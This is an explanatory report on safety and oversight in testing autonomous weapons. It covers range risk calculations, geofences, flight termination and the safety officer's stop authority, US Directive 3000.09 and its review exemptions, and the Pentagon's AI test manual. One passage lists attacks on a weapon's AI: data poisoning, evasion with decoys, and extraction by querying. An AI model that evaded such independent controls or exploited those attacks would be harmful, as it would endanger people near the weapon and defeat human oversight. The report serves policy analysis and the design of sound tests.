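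The example passes easily, but it depends on numbers that testers of a new weapon may not know. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | Probability of failure | Lethal area | Expected casualties per million flights | Compared with the public limit of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Original example | 0.01 | 50 m² | 5 | One-twentieth |
| New drone, with failure treated as certain | 1 | 50 m² | 500 | Five times |
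| Live warhead still armed outside the range | 0.01 | 2,000 m² | 200 | Twice |

A cautious planner may assume that a drone with no flight record will fail. The range can still fly it, but has to reduce the number of people beneath it or add equipment that keeps it inside the boundary. The live-warhead case uses an invented lethal area, but it shows why a munition should not be able to explode after leaving the range.

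The limit per mission also doesn't cap the total risk of a long programme. A thousand flights at 5 in a million each add up to 0.005 expected casualties, or a 1 in 200 chance of hurting someone if each accident injures one person. Standard 321 has annual criteria for this reason.

### Keeping a drone inside its limits

Testing a drone requires more safeguards than testing a gun because a drone can change course after launch. Ranges usually combine several safeguards, each for a different failure.

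**Arming limits** keep the warhead safe until the munition has launched properly and reached an approved area. The system should require more than one independent sign of each condition. A position reading alone is weak protection because a navigation error could show the munition inside the range when it is outside. Where its design allows, the warhead should also return to a safe state if the flight goes wrong.

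A geofence has to lie some distance inside the true edge of the range, because a drone travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres during a five-second delay before it starts to turn. The geofence also needs an accurate position for the drone, so it may fail if somebody jams or falsifies the satellite signal.

**Lost-link behaviour** is what the drone does when its radio connection breaks. It might circle and wait, return to base, land or end its flight. The right choice depends on the test, since a drone that returns with a live warhead could endanger the launch crew. Testers should break the link on purpose during unarmed flights to check that the programmed response works. In August 2010 a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link and should have landed. A software fault prevented this, and the helicopter flew 23 miles towards Washington and into restricted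 airspace before controllers regained contact, according to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*.

**A flight termination system** is independent equipment that ends the flight when the drone leaves its permitted limits. It may stop the engine, open a parachute or force the drone into the ground. Some systems act only on a command from the range, while others also act if they lose contact with the range's transmitter. The second design still ends the flight if the radio fails, but brief interference can cause it to destroy a working drone.

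The council's Standard 319 sets a reliability target of 99.9% with 95% confidence for flight termination systems. Engineers would need 2,995 successes in a row to demonstrate that by trials alone, so they mainly rely on duplicate parts, analysis of the design and demanding tests of each component. These measures make the system expensive and add weight, which is a particular problem for a small, cheap drone. A range may be able to do without a termination system if the drone's fuel or battery cannot carry it beyond an empty area.

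The main advantage of flight termination over a geofence on the AI's own computer is that it works independently of that computer. If the computer freezes, flight control and the geofence may fail together. A faulty update or a wrong position could also make both fail. CHIRP, a British aviation safety reporting programme, describes an accident in which a drone veered off because its flight software commanded too much throttle. A geofence that could only correct the drone's course through the same software might not have helped.

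Suppose, for illustration, that a drone heads for the boundary in 1 flight in 100 and its geofence fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures were unrelated, the drone would escape in 1 flight in 10,000. But if half of the faults that send the drone toward the boundary also disabled the geofence, it would escape in about 1 flight in 200. An independent termination system that meets the 99.9% target would reduce this to about 1 in 200,000 if added to the geofence, or 1 in 100,000 if used alone.

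These calculations assume that the termination system shares no weakness with the drone, but both may use the same satellite signals or crowded radio frequencies. In the accident that CHIRP describes, the pilot's termination command failed from the main controller but worked from a backup. By then the drone was out of control near an airfield hangar, and witnesses heard it hit what they thought was a parked aircraft. A backup controller is useful, but the crew has to switch to it in time.

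Runtime assurance can make such emergencies rarer by having a simpler, trusted controller take over before the AI breaks a safety limit. Termination is still necessary because the trusted controller needs a working aircraft.

### The range safety officer

The range safety officer can stop a test even if the test director wants to continue. Different people hold the two jobs because the director's deadlines, budget and need for data can conflict with safety. An operations conductor for the US Navy's target drones told Naval Aviation News (2024) that she was responsible for an operation's success but that safety came first. That priority is easier to keep when someone with no stake in the result can stop the test. A talk published by the Flight Test Safety Committee also treats range safety and the test team's leadership as separate parts of risk management.

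Before the test, the officer and the team agree on what will trigger a stop, such as a line on the map, a minimum height, loss of tracking or a missed turn. The trigger has to allow for human delay. If the officer needs ten seconds to notice a fault, decide and send the command, a drone flying at 30 metres a second will travel 300 metres in that time. A target drone at 515 knots would travel about 2.6 kilometres. Without an agreed trigger, the officer may spend those seconds wondering whether the drone is about to correct itself, much as the Chancellorsville's crew did.

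Like the Patriot crews, the officer needs information from sources other than the weapon, such as the range's own radar and cameras. The officer should also hear about any equipment faults before launch, and everyone in the danger area should be able to call a stop. These rules should cover support crews and vehicles that seem idle, because drone-boat collisions in US tests in 2025 showed the risk.

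No officer could have stopped the burst at Lohatla. When a weapon can cause harm in two seconds, the range has to rely on stops, cut-outs and distance.

### What autonomy changes

A loitering munition flying at 30 metres a second for 20 minutes can travel 36 kilometres. If it could fly in any direction, its danger zone would be a circle of about 4,070 square kilometres, before adding room for wind or fragments. Engineers could limit the fuel or battery charge to five minutes of flight, which would reduce the reach to 9 kilometres and the area to about 254 square kilometres. Without such a limit, a range that cannot clear the full circle has to depend on equipment that reliably ends the flight at a boundary.

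Conventional missiles can also fly a long way, but planners usually know their intended path and can calculate how a broken engine or a stuck fin would change it. An autonomous munition's software may change its course even when every part is working, so the team can't treat an unexpected turn as clear evidence of a fault.

Target drones are starting to pose the same problem. The BQM-177A is a target drone that imitates subsonic anti-ship missiles. NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation procurement command, reported that it had added some autonomy to the drone so that it could manoeuvre more like a real threat. This gives a ship's crew better practice, but makes it harder for them to tell a planned manoeuvre from a failure. Safety staff therefore need to judge the drone against firm limits on position, height and speed, rather than by whether its path looks right.

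A wrong choice of target undermines the casualty calculation more seriously. The formula assumes that a failed drone comes down without regard to where people are. But software that looks for vehicles will fly towards them, and some have people inside, so the low population of the surrounding countryside hardly affects the risk. Suppose the drone in the earlier example has a 0.01 probability of attacking a truck with two people in it, and that both would be casualties. The expected number of casualties is then 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 per flight, which is 4,000 times the original result and 200 times the public limit. Even if an occupied truck came within reach on only 1 flight in 100, the result would be 200 in a million, still twice the limit.

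A geofence does not protect the truck if the truck is inside it. Flight termination can help only if someone notices the mistake in time, and a drone diving at the wrong vehicle may appear to be flying normally until the last moments. From 600 metres away, it would reach the vehicle in 20 seconds. The safety officer therefore needs to see which object the software has selected, as well as where the drone is flying.

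The most dependable protection is to remove people from every place the munition could attack. Testers can use remote cameras instead of camera crews and keep recovery vehicles outside the boundary until the weapon is safe. They can also leave empty decoy vehicles near the intended target to record target-selection errors without putting a driver at risk.

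## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the systems that need special approval

Directive 3000.09 governs whether the US armed forces may develop or field an autonomous weapon, whereas range rules protect people during a test. The Pentagon's most senior officials must approve some of these weapons, but the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

The Department of Defense first issued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major update. The core of the policy stayed the same, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023), but some of the new wording matters to testers.

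### Standards for every weapon

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use, including testing. It leaves out cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that a weapon's design must allow, and the judgment can come well before the attack. An officer might study an area, conclude that no civilians are there, and send a munition to hunt for radars in it for half an hour. The officer has then used judgment, even though nobody approves the attack itself. How much judgment is enough depends on the weapon and the place, so a fixed rule would be hard to write. But testers cannot measure "appropriate" on a range, and "meaningful human control", the rival phrase in international talks, has much the same problem.

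Limits on each attack are easier to test. The directive requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or request further input from the operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time. A test team could give a loitering munition ten minutes and a box five kilometres wide, hide the target until the eleventh minute, and see whether the munition still attacks it. If the team also cuts the radio link, the munition cannot request input and has to break off. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so a weapon that searches a whole province for hours could comply if its commander intended it to.

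The directive requires realistic testing against an opponent who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. This applies to every purchasing route the Pentagon uses, including faster ones. Testers also have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions that nobody designed and that appear only when the system operates in complicated surroundings. A later document, Manual 5000.101, covers how to gather the evidence.

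In 2012 the Pentagon wrote that these measures would "ensure" that a weapon worked as expected. Since 2023 they have only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that it will. The newer wording is more realistic about learned software, but it gives officials more discretion over how much evidence is enough. Under the directive, officials are supposed to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but no figure is given. Range planners, by contrast, have a numerical limit on the risk a test poses to the public.

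The directive bases retesting after later changes on a weapon's operating states and the possible transitions between them. For a loitering munition, the states might be searching, tracking and attacking. If an update creates a new state, testers examine how the weapon behaves in it. If an update changes the transitions, for example by letting the munition go from searching to attacking without confirming the target, the Pentagon's operational test director may order a new test of the whole system.

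This method suits rule-based software better than machine learning. Retraining a target-recognition model can cause a munition to attack different vehicles without altering any state or move. The directive covers such an update only through its general requirement for "appropriate" testing of any change. The Department of Defense's 2012 text did not have that qualifier, and it also required regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work.

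### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval twice, each time from three officials. The table lists the main points they must verify under the directive.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
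| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and procedures allow for it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences, and takes account of risks to non-targets | Safety and security features are in place, and someone monitors changes in conditions, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
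| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For weapons that use AI, the officials also check that the programme follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and its plan for putting them into practice.

Neither approval authorises firing on a range. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes, and after an early design review in others. Before that point, a prototype can fly and even release a live munition without any senior review. Most developmental and operational testing takes place between the two approvals. Throughout, the people near the weapon depend on the range's own safety rules, because the three officials may not have looked at the weapon yet or may have seen only the plans.

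The approval before fielding applies when the military makes a weapon available for operational use, which the directive explicitly separates from tests, exercises and experiments. That distinction may become harder to maintain. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would try out autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Combat is operational use in the ordinary sense, so an autonomous weapon tested there would still need approval unless it was exempt or had a waiver.

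In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require the Pentagon to announce it. The 2012 version said the legal review could not be waived, and the 2023 version omits this exception. The omission may matter little, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover requires the armed forces to review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The testing requirements also still apply under a waiver. The main effect of a waiver is that senior officials no longer check whether the tests were good enough.

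### Three weapons in the flowchart

The directive includes a flowchart with four questions for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. If the answer to any of them is "yes", the weapon goes through the ordinary approval procedures.

Suppose a drone homes in on a tank its operator has marked. The first question in the flowchart is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or it has only semi-autonomous uses. The operator chose the target, so the answer is yes and the drone needs no senior review. The programme still has to test the drone and have lawyers review it. Pentagon guidance should also require the programme to record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

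If the same drone has a second mode in which it picks targets by itself, it needs senior review, however rarely the army plans to use that mode. A software update that adds the mode to an existing drone also makes review necessary. But the exemption depends on how the weapon's makers and users *intend* it to work. A company might argue that autonomous features present in the software but switched off do not count, and the directive does not clearly settle this.

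The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle be unable to choose new targets when communications failed. The 2023 version drops this rule. A drone programmed to choose targets after jamming would still need review, because that is an autonomous mode. But if a fault made the drone do so, only the general duty to minimise failures would apply, and testers no longer have a clear rule to check this behaviour against.

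The second weapon is a gun that defends a crewed warship against incoming missiles. It fires by itself while a sailor watches and can stop it, so it is autonomous and the answer to the opening question is no. The next step in the flowchart exempts supervised weapons from senior review if they defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, and are for use against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. The gun qualifies. So would a system like Patriot in its automatic mode when it protects a base from missiles, even though Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

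The exemption would not cover the gun if it fired without supervision, or if the navy wanted it to seek out boats that were not attacking. But since 2023 the exemption has covered networked defence, in which the weapon can be some distance from the base it protects. The Pentagon also added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, and the flowchart's next question is about this exemption. The last question is about the exemption for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

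The third weapon, a loitering munition that searches a square of the map for any tank, qualifies for none of the four exemptions and needs both reviews. No operator has selected a particular tank, and the munition is not defending anything. Adding live video and an abort button would not exempt it, because the directive exempts supervised lethal weapons only when they are for defence.

### How far a target group stretches

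A specific target group falls between a single marked tank and "any tank." If an operator selects a column of eight tanks, a weapon that attacks only those eight is semi-autonomous. Just Security's example of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive shows how quickly that classification can become hard to apply.

A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 20 seconds and 10 kilometres in 20 minutes. If it could have gone in any direction, the area a drone might have to search grows from less than 0.1 square kilometres after 20 seconds to about 314 after 20 minutes. The larger area is far more likely to contain tanks that the operator never saw, or tractors that the software could misclassify as tanks.

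A fire-and-forget missile that arrives within seconds can often meet the directive's condition that it should be likely to find only the selected targets, but a munition searching 314 square kilometres could hardly do so. However, the directive does not apply this condition to every attack on a target group, and its definition of a group sets no limit on time, distance or number. It also does not explain what happens if a ninth tank joins a selected column of eight.

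One workable rule would be that the operator's choice still holds if the drones, or another aircraft, have kept each of the eight tanks in view since the operator selected them. If they have lost the tanks and are looking for vehicles of the same type, the software is making a new choice. Testers could check this from the flight recordings. The current text does not require unbroken tracking, though, and smoke or trees would interrupt it often enough that many useful weapons would count as autonomous under this rule.

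### Disputes over the threshold

The review procedure used to draw frequent complaints. After the 2023 revision, experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the flowchart and a new working group had turned an amorphous process into one that programmes could follow, without major new limits on autonomous weapons. The changes cleared up much of the confusion about how to get a review, but less of the confusion about which weapons need one.

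Officials who want faster approvals rarely single out the directive. Hegseth complained in September 2026 that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", but he was talking about buying weapons in general. In a memorandum he signed the same month, he told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as a risk in itself and to finish legal reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many supervised counter-drone weapons would be exempt from senior review, so the legal review and safety tests matter more for them.

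Little about senior review is public, so it is hard to judge whether it is too slow. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, made this secrecy one of its main objections. It cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the review. Human Rights Watch also reported that in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to tell civil society groups whether any had.

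That finding could have a good or a bad explanation. Programmes may have kept an operator in charge of choosing targets to stay below the threshold for review, in which case the directive influenced their designs without a single review. They may also have stayed below it by interpreting "specific target group" loosely. Or the Pentagon may have held reviews in secret. Publishing the number of reviews, approvals and waivers each year would help outsiders tell which explanation is right, and need not reveal how any weapon works.

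Human Rights Watch also asked who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive leaves the first decision largely to the armed service or agency developing the weapon, which has to submit it for review. The working group of Pentagon officials advises on borderline cases when a service asks. A service that wrongly classifies its drone as semi-autonomous may therefore never get a second opinion, although it should have a written record of its reasons.

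Human Rights Watch and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic argued more broadly that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop instead of adequately controlling them. The directive does give the weapons a recognised route to approval, but that route includes tests and legal checks that would be missing without a policy. The criticism is therefore strongest when the directive is compared with a ban or a binding treaty.

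Writing in *Just Security*, Noah Tan wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than replace them. A clearer boundary between weapons that need special review and those that don't would help whichever side wins the debate over how strict the review should be. The military services could plan around it, and it would be harder for critics to claim, or for the Pentagon to deny, that a weapon had escaped review.

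Clear definitions are of little use if the checks behind them are weak. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional audit office, reported on the AI plan that the directive requires weapons to follow. As of April, 29 of the plan's 64 actions were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), and in February the responsible office had filled three of its ten posts. GAO also surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four reported that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

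The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Some were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision-making tools as well as weapons. The survey suggests that officials should not take monitoring for granted when they verify it before fielding, but it does not show that an unsafe weapon passed senior review.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The directive binds the Pentagon. In 2026, one of the Pentagon's suppliers, Anthropic, which makes the AI chatbot Claude, also wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

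President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. Hegseth sought to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. AP's June 2026 report mentions the lawsuit but not how the courts had responded.

The phrase "fully autonomous weapons" would at least cover weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision, though the directive does not use it as a category. The directive allows the Pentagon to develop and field such weapons if they pass the reviews, so "any lawful use" would include them. Anthropic was therefore asking for a stricter rule than the government had set for itself.

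The administration explained its reasoning in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or to disable or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a serious concern because a supplier that withdrew its software during a war could put soldiers at risk. There is also a democratic argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country fights.

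One argument for a contractual limit is that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive or waive the reviews without outside approval, but could not change a contract without the supplier's agreement. A company also knows things about its model's weaknesses that the customer may not, and a chatbot's developer has reason to be wary of uses it did not design the product for. But a contract is a clumsy way to make weapons policy, because it covers only one supplier and the Pentagon can buy from another.

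The directive does not cover some of the military's most consequential uses of AI. *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* ("Death by a thousand cuts"), an article from the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, cites a Washington Post report that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify almost 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. That is an average of one target about every 90 seconds, though several teams may have worked at once. If people decided on each strike, the chatbot was not an autonomous weapon, and the directive does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system. The people approving the strikes could still have had the same automation bias as a weapon's operator.

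### The rewrite that missed its deadline

In NSPM-11, Trump gave the defence secretary until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of it after that. The update has to "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum does not mention the senior reviews or human judgment over the use of force, so the Pentagon could keep, loosen or tighten either.

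*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the American privacy organisation EPIC, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum itself is more mixed on weapons. In it, the White House called for "rigorous" testing and for AI systems that people can monitor and correct. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, and asked for a plan that includes an AI test range. But the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, which could discourage suppliers from seeking limits like Anthropic's. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for test and evaluation.

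RTVI, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive but had not produced a new edition by the end of September. None appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon might have issued a restricted version, but it would find that hard to keep from Congress because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 also requires a yearly report to the committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements keep Congress informed but don't ban any weapon or require a person to approve an attack.

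The Pentagon is building an organisation to use such weapons on a large scale. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the new command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The milestones she lists do not include a new directive, but the command will need one, or at least an amendment to the current one. Hegseth wants to give the command "service-like authorities", and the 2023 directive makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. Unless the Pentagon adds the new command to that list, it may be unclear who must submit a weapon that the command develops.

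Congress may have a say in this, because a new unified command needs authority in law. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for it in the annual defence bill as "tenuous". The memo that Vincent obtained states that the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. Control of the committees that oversee him will also change, because Democrats won both chambers in November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists Jack Reed and Adam Smith as next in line to chair the Senate and House armed services committees from January 2027.

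## The Pentagon's test manual for AI weapons and how much testing is enough

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous weapon will work as expected, but testers have to decide what evidence would justify that confidence. Their main instructions are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing and live fire test and evaluation of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, whichever purchasing route a programme follows. It sets no minimum number of trials or maximum failure rate.

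The manual may no longer apply as written. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that issued it by about half. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), who leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, to make sure existing AI policy matched the strategy, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Neither step by itself cancelled the manual, but a test team should confirm which edition is in force before relying on it.

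The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a loitering munition that recognises tanks from labelled pictures, but not a drone that learned to manoeuvre in a simulator through reinforcement learning, or a chatbot that suggests targets. Such systems may still need operational tests under other rules, but their testers have less guidance, even though these kinds of AI probably require more of it.

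### Data the developer has never seen

A developer who knows the test data can train a model to do well on that data and little else. To prevent this, the manual divides a programme's data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it with the second. They share the third with the testers, and both use it to check the finished model. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It shares no examples with the other three. It must include conditions unlike those in training and may include faulty inputs.

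For a munition that attacks tanks, the independent set might contain tanks under netting or snow, a tractor with a pipe on its roof, and a blank frame from a broken camera. The test data can be too similar to the training data even without duplicates. If the developers photographed ten tanks and the testers photographed the same ten a minute later, the two sets would share no picture but be nearly identical. Among other ways to judge a test, the manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data, and how well they match the place where troops will use the weapon. Testers can do neither without seeing the training data, which a company may regard as a trade secret, so the manual tells them to help get access written into the purchase contract.

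An independent test set also becomes less useful with repeated use. Whenever testers explain a failure to the developers, they reveal something about the hidden examples, and after several rounds the model may have improved more on those examples than on others. The manual suggests enlarging the set over time, which helps if the new examples are of different kinds from the old ones.

Testers also have to examine the model that soldiers will receive. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and engineers often compress a model to fit the small computer inside a drone. Retraining or compression can change which vehicles the model recognises, so a good score on the developer's machine is only indirect evidence about the version soldiers receive.

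The manual requires test strategies to report accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all the model's classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of the vehicles it labels as tanks that are tanks, and recall is the share of the actual tanks that it finds. The three can differ widely for the same software. If it examines 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them tanks, and labels 60 as tanks, 45 of them correctly, its accuracy is 98% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 75%. If the munition attacked everything it labelled a tank, one attack in four would hit a vehicle that wasn't a tank.

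Precision also falls when targets are scarce. With the same error rates but only five tanks among the 1,000 vehicles, precision would be about 22%. The Patriot crews faced this problem in 2003, when friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. A test range full of tanks will make the software look more precise than it would be on a road full of civilian traffic.

### Operators and attackers in the trial

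The manual has testers evaluate the operator as well as the system. They measure how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. They also check whether operators can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

Testers can run that last check by planting faults. They could make the software label a bus as a tank in a few simulated attacks out of a hundred, without warning the operator, and record how many of these the operator stops. The faults must be rare, because an operator who expects one every few minutes will be far more alert than a Patriot crew in its 23rd hour of boredom. This makes the trial slow and expensive. Testers also lack settled pass marks. In its 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense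 concedes that its measures of how people and autonomous machines work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature".

For live fire test and evaluation, the manual adds attacks on the AI itself to the usual shots at and from the system. Testers must include data poisoning (tampering with the data used to train or check the model) and evasion (deceiving the finished model, perhaps with a decoy or a painted pattern). They must also try to extract useful information from the system by querying it. A small drone may be exempt from live fire testing, but it should still be assessed for malicious data poisoning, because operational test plans must account for that too.

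### Risk assessments and retesting

The manual describes two kinds of risk assessment to help testers decide how much to test. One sets the level of testing in proportion to risk. The other examines how a failure would affect the users, the mission and the programme. The Department of Defense wants these risks expressed in numbers "where possible", but provides no formula for turning a risk into a number of trials. The manual also contains very little about the safety of the test itself. Planners have to consider range safety when they describe the facilities they will use, but for other safety matters they depend on the range's own rules.

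The manual's requirements for retesting suit learned models better than the directive's method, which looks for changes in a weapon's operating states. Test plans must record when and how often developers train each model, including any training during the test, and which earlier tests the team will repeat afterwards. The programme manager must also set criteria for when to retest the weapon once it is in service. Testers have to help detect "data drift", in which the weapon's inputs gradually come to differ from its training data as the world changes, even if the software stays the same. An enemy that welds metal cages onto its tanks could cause drift within weeks. Monitoring may include automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version of the software.

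Each programme sets its own triggers for retesting, and a manager with a deadline has a reason to make them loose. A trigger such as "a significant change in performance" is open to dispute. "Any retraining of the model that selects targets" is clearer, but it could require constant retesting of a weapon that receives updates every month. Under the manual, testers should automate as much as they can. A computer can recheck a new model against thousands of stored pictures overnight, but testers cannot repeat live firings that way.

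### How many firings without a failure?

Statistics can at least show what a given number of successful firings is worth. Let *p* be the probability that any one firing fails. If the firings are independent, the probability that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need a run so long that a weapon with that failure rate would complete it without a failure no more than 5% of the time:

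(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives 298.1, so testers need 299 successes.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---:|
| Failure rate below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. The formula can also be used to work out a limit on the failure rate from the number of perfect firings. Ten perfect firings show only that the rate is probably below 26%, so a weapon that hit the right target every time could still go wrong in one attack out of five. Twenty perfect firings lower the limit to 14%.

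The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, a run of 299 successes would happen at most one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the weapon is good enough.

Good weapons will also often fail this test. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half what the 1% claim allows, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 firings. Testers can allow for failures by planning a longer test from the start, with 473 firings to permit one failure or 628 to permit two. They should not start with 299, see a failure and then keep firing until the results look better, because that raises the chance of passing a bad weapon.

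### What the calculation assumes

The team must first define what counts as a failure. A munition that flies past a tank and one that dives at a bus have both failed, but the second error is much worse. If testers count both together, a weapon that rarely finds anything may look more dangerous than one that sometimes attacks civilians. Each kind of error therefore needs a separate count and limit.

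The definition of a trial matters just as much, because an error rate that sounds tiny per vehicle can be unacceptable per flight. On one flight, a loitering munition might examine 200 vehicles that it should leave alone. If it had a 0.1% chance of wrongly choosing each one, and the errors were independent, it would have an 18% chance of attacking at least one of them.

The trials also have to resemble the weapon's future use. A random sample of realistic conditions is enough to estimate an average failure rate, so testers don't need to try all 9.8 million combinations in the earlier example. But an average can hide a condition in which the weapon always fails. If it snowed in one trial in 1,000 and the software failed every time, 299 random trials would miss the problem about 74% of the time. Testers who already suspect that snow causes failures should test it separately, which may take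 hundreds more trials.

The assumption that the trials are independent is probably the hardest to satisfy. If testers send the munition 299 times against the same ten hulks on the same sunny range, they learn much more about those hulks than about tanks in general. Their evidence on whether the software recognises an unfamiliar tank may be closer to that from ten trials than from 299.

Finally, the weapon has to stay the same throughout testing. If developers retrain the model after the 200th firing, the strict approach is to start again. Testers could keep some of the earlier results if they had good evidence that the update did not change the relevant behaviour, but that is hard to show for a learned model.

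Live firings alone can hardly meet these conditions. A range that conducted two a day for 250 days a year would need about seven months to complete 299 firings and six years to complete 2,995, by which time the army would probably be using different software. A loitering munition destroys itself when it completes its attack, so at a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, the longer series would cost almost $300 million in munitions alone.

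Testers can get much more evidence about target selection from unarmed flights than from live firings, because the same software makes many choices on each flight. A hundred flights past 30 vehicles each would produce 3,000 choices, though choices made on the same flight are not fully independent because they share the same weather and camera. Testers still need live firings to check what unarmed flights leave out, such as whether the warhead arms at the right time and whether the launch disturbs the sensors.

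### Joining simulation to live trials

Simulation can supply 2,995 trials in an afternoon, but the resulting confidence applies only to the simulated weapon. If glare from wet roads caused one real attack in 200 to go wrong, and the simulator did not model glare, a million simulated attacks would not reveal the fault. Thirty live attacks would have only a 14% chance of exposing it, and testers would need 598 for a 95% chance.

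Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for certifying that there are none. Engineers can run thousands of variations to find the point where the software starts to confuse tanks and tractors, then run their few live trials near that point. They can also replay an accident and try events too dangerous to stage. The manual calls for simulation of rare and dangerous conditions, and it requires formal checks that a simulator represents the weapon and its surroundings well enough for the purpose.

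The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook, which advises government engineers on developmental testing, recommends combining live testing with simulation in "live, virtual, and constructive" testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people in simulators, and "constructive" means simulated people and equipment. For example, a real munition could fly over an empty range while its computer receives images of simulated tanks and buses, and an operator elsewhere watches it as though the attack were real. No one is hurt if the software picks a bus, because the bus is simulated. The test uses a real flight, real radio delay and a real operator's reactions, but it can't fully test the camera because the images are simulated.

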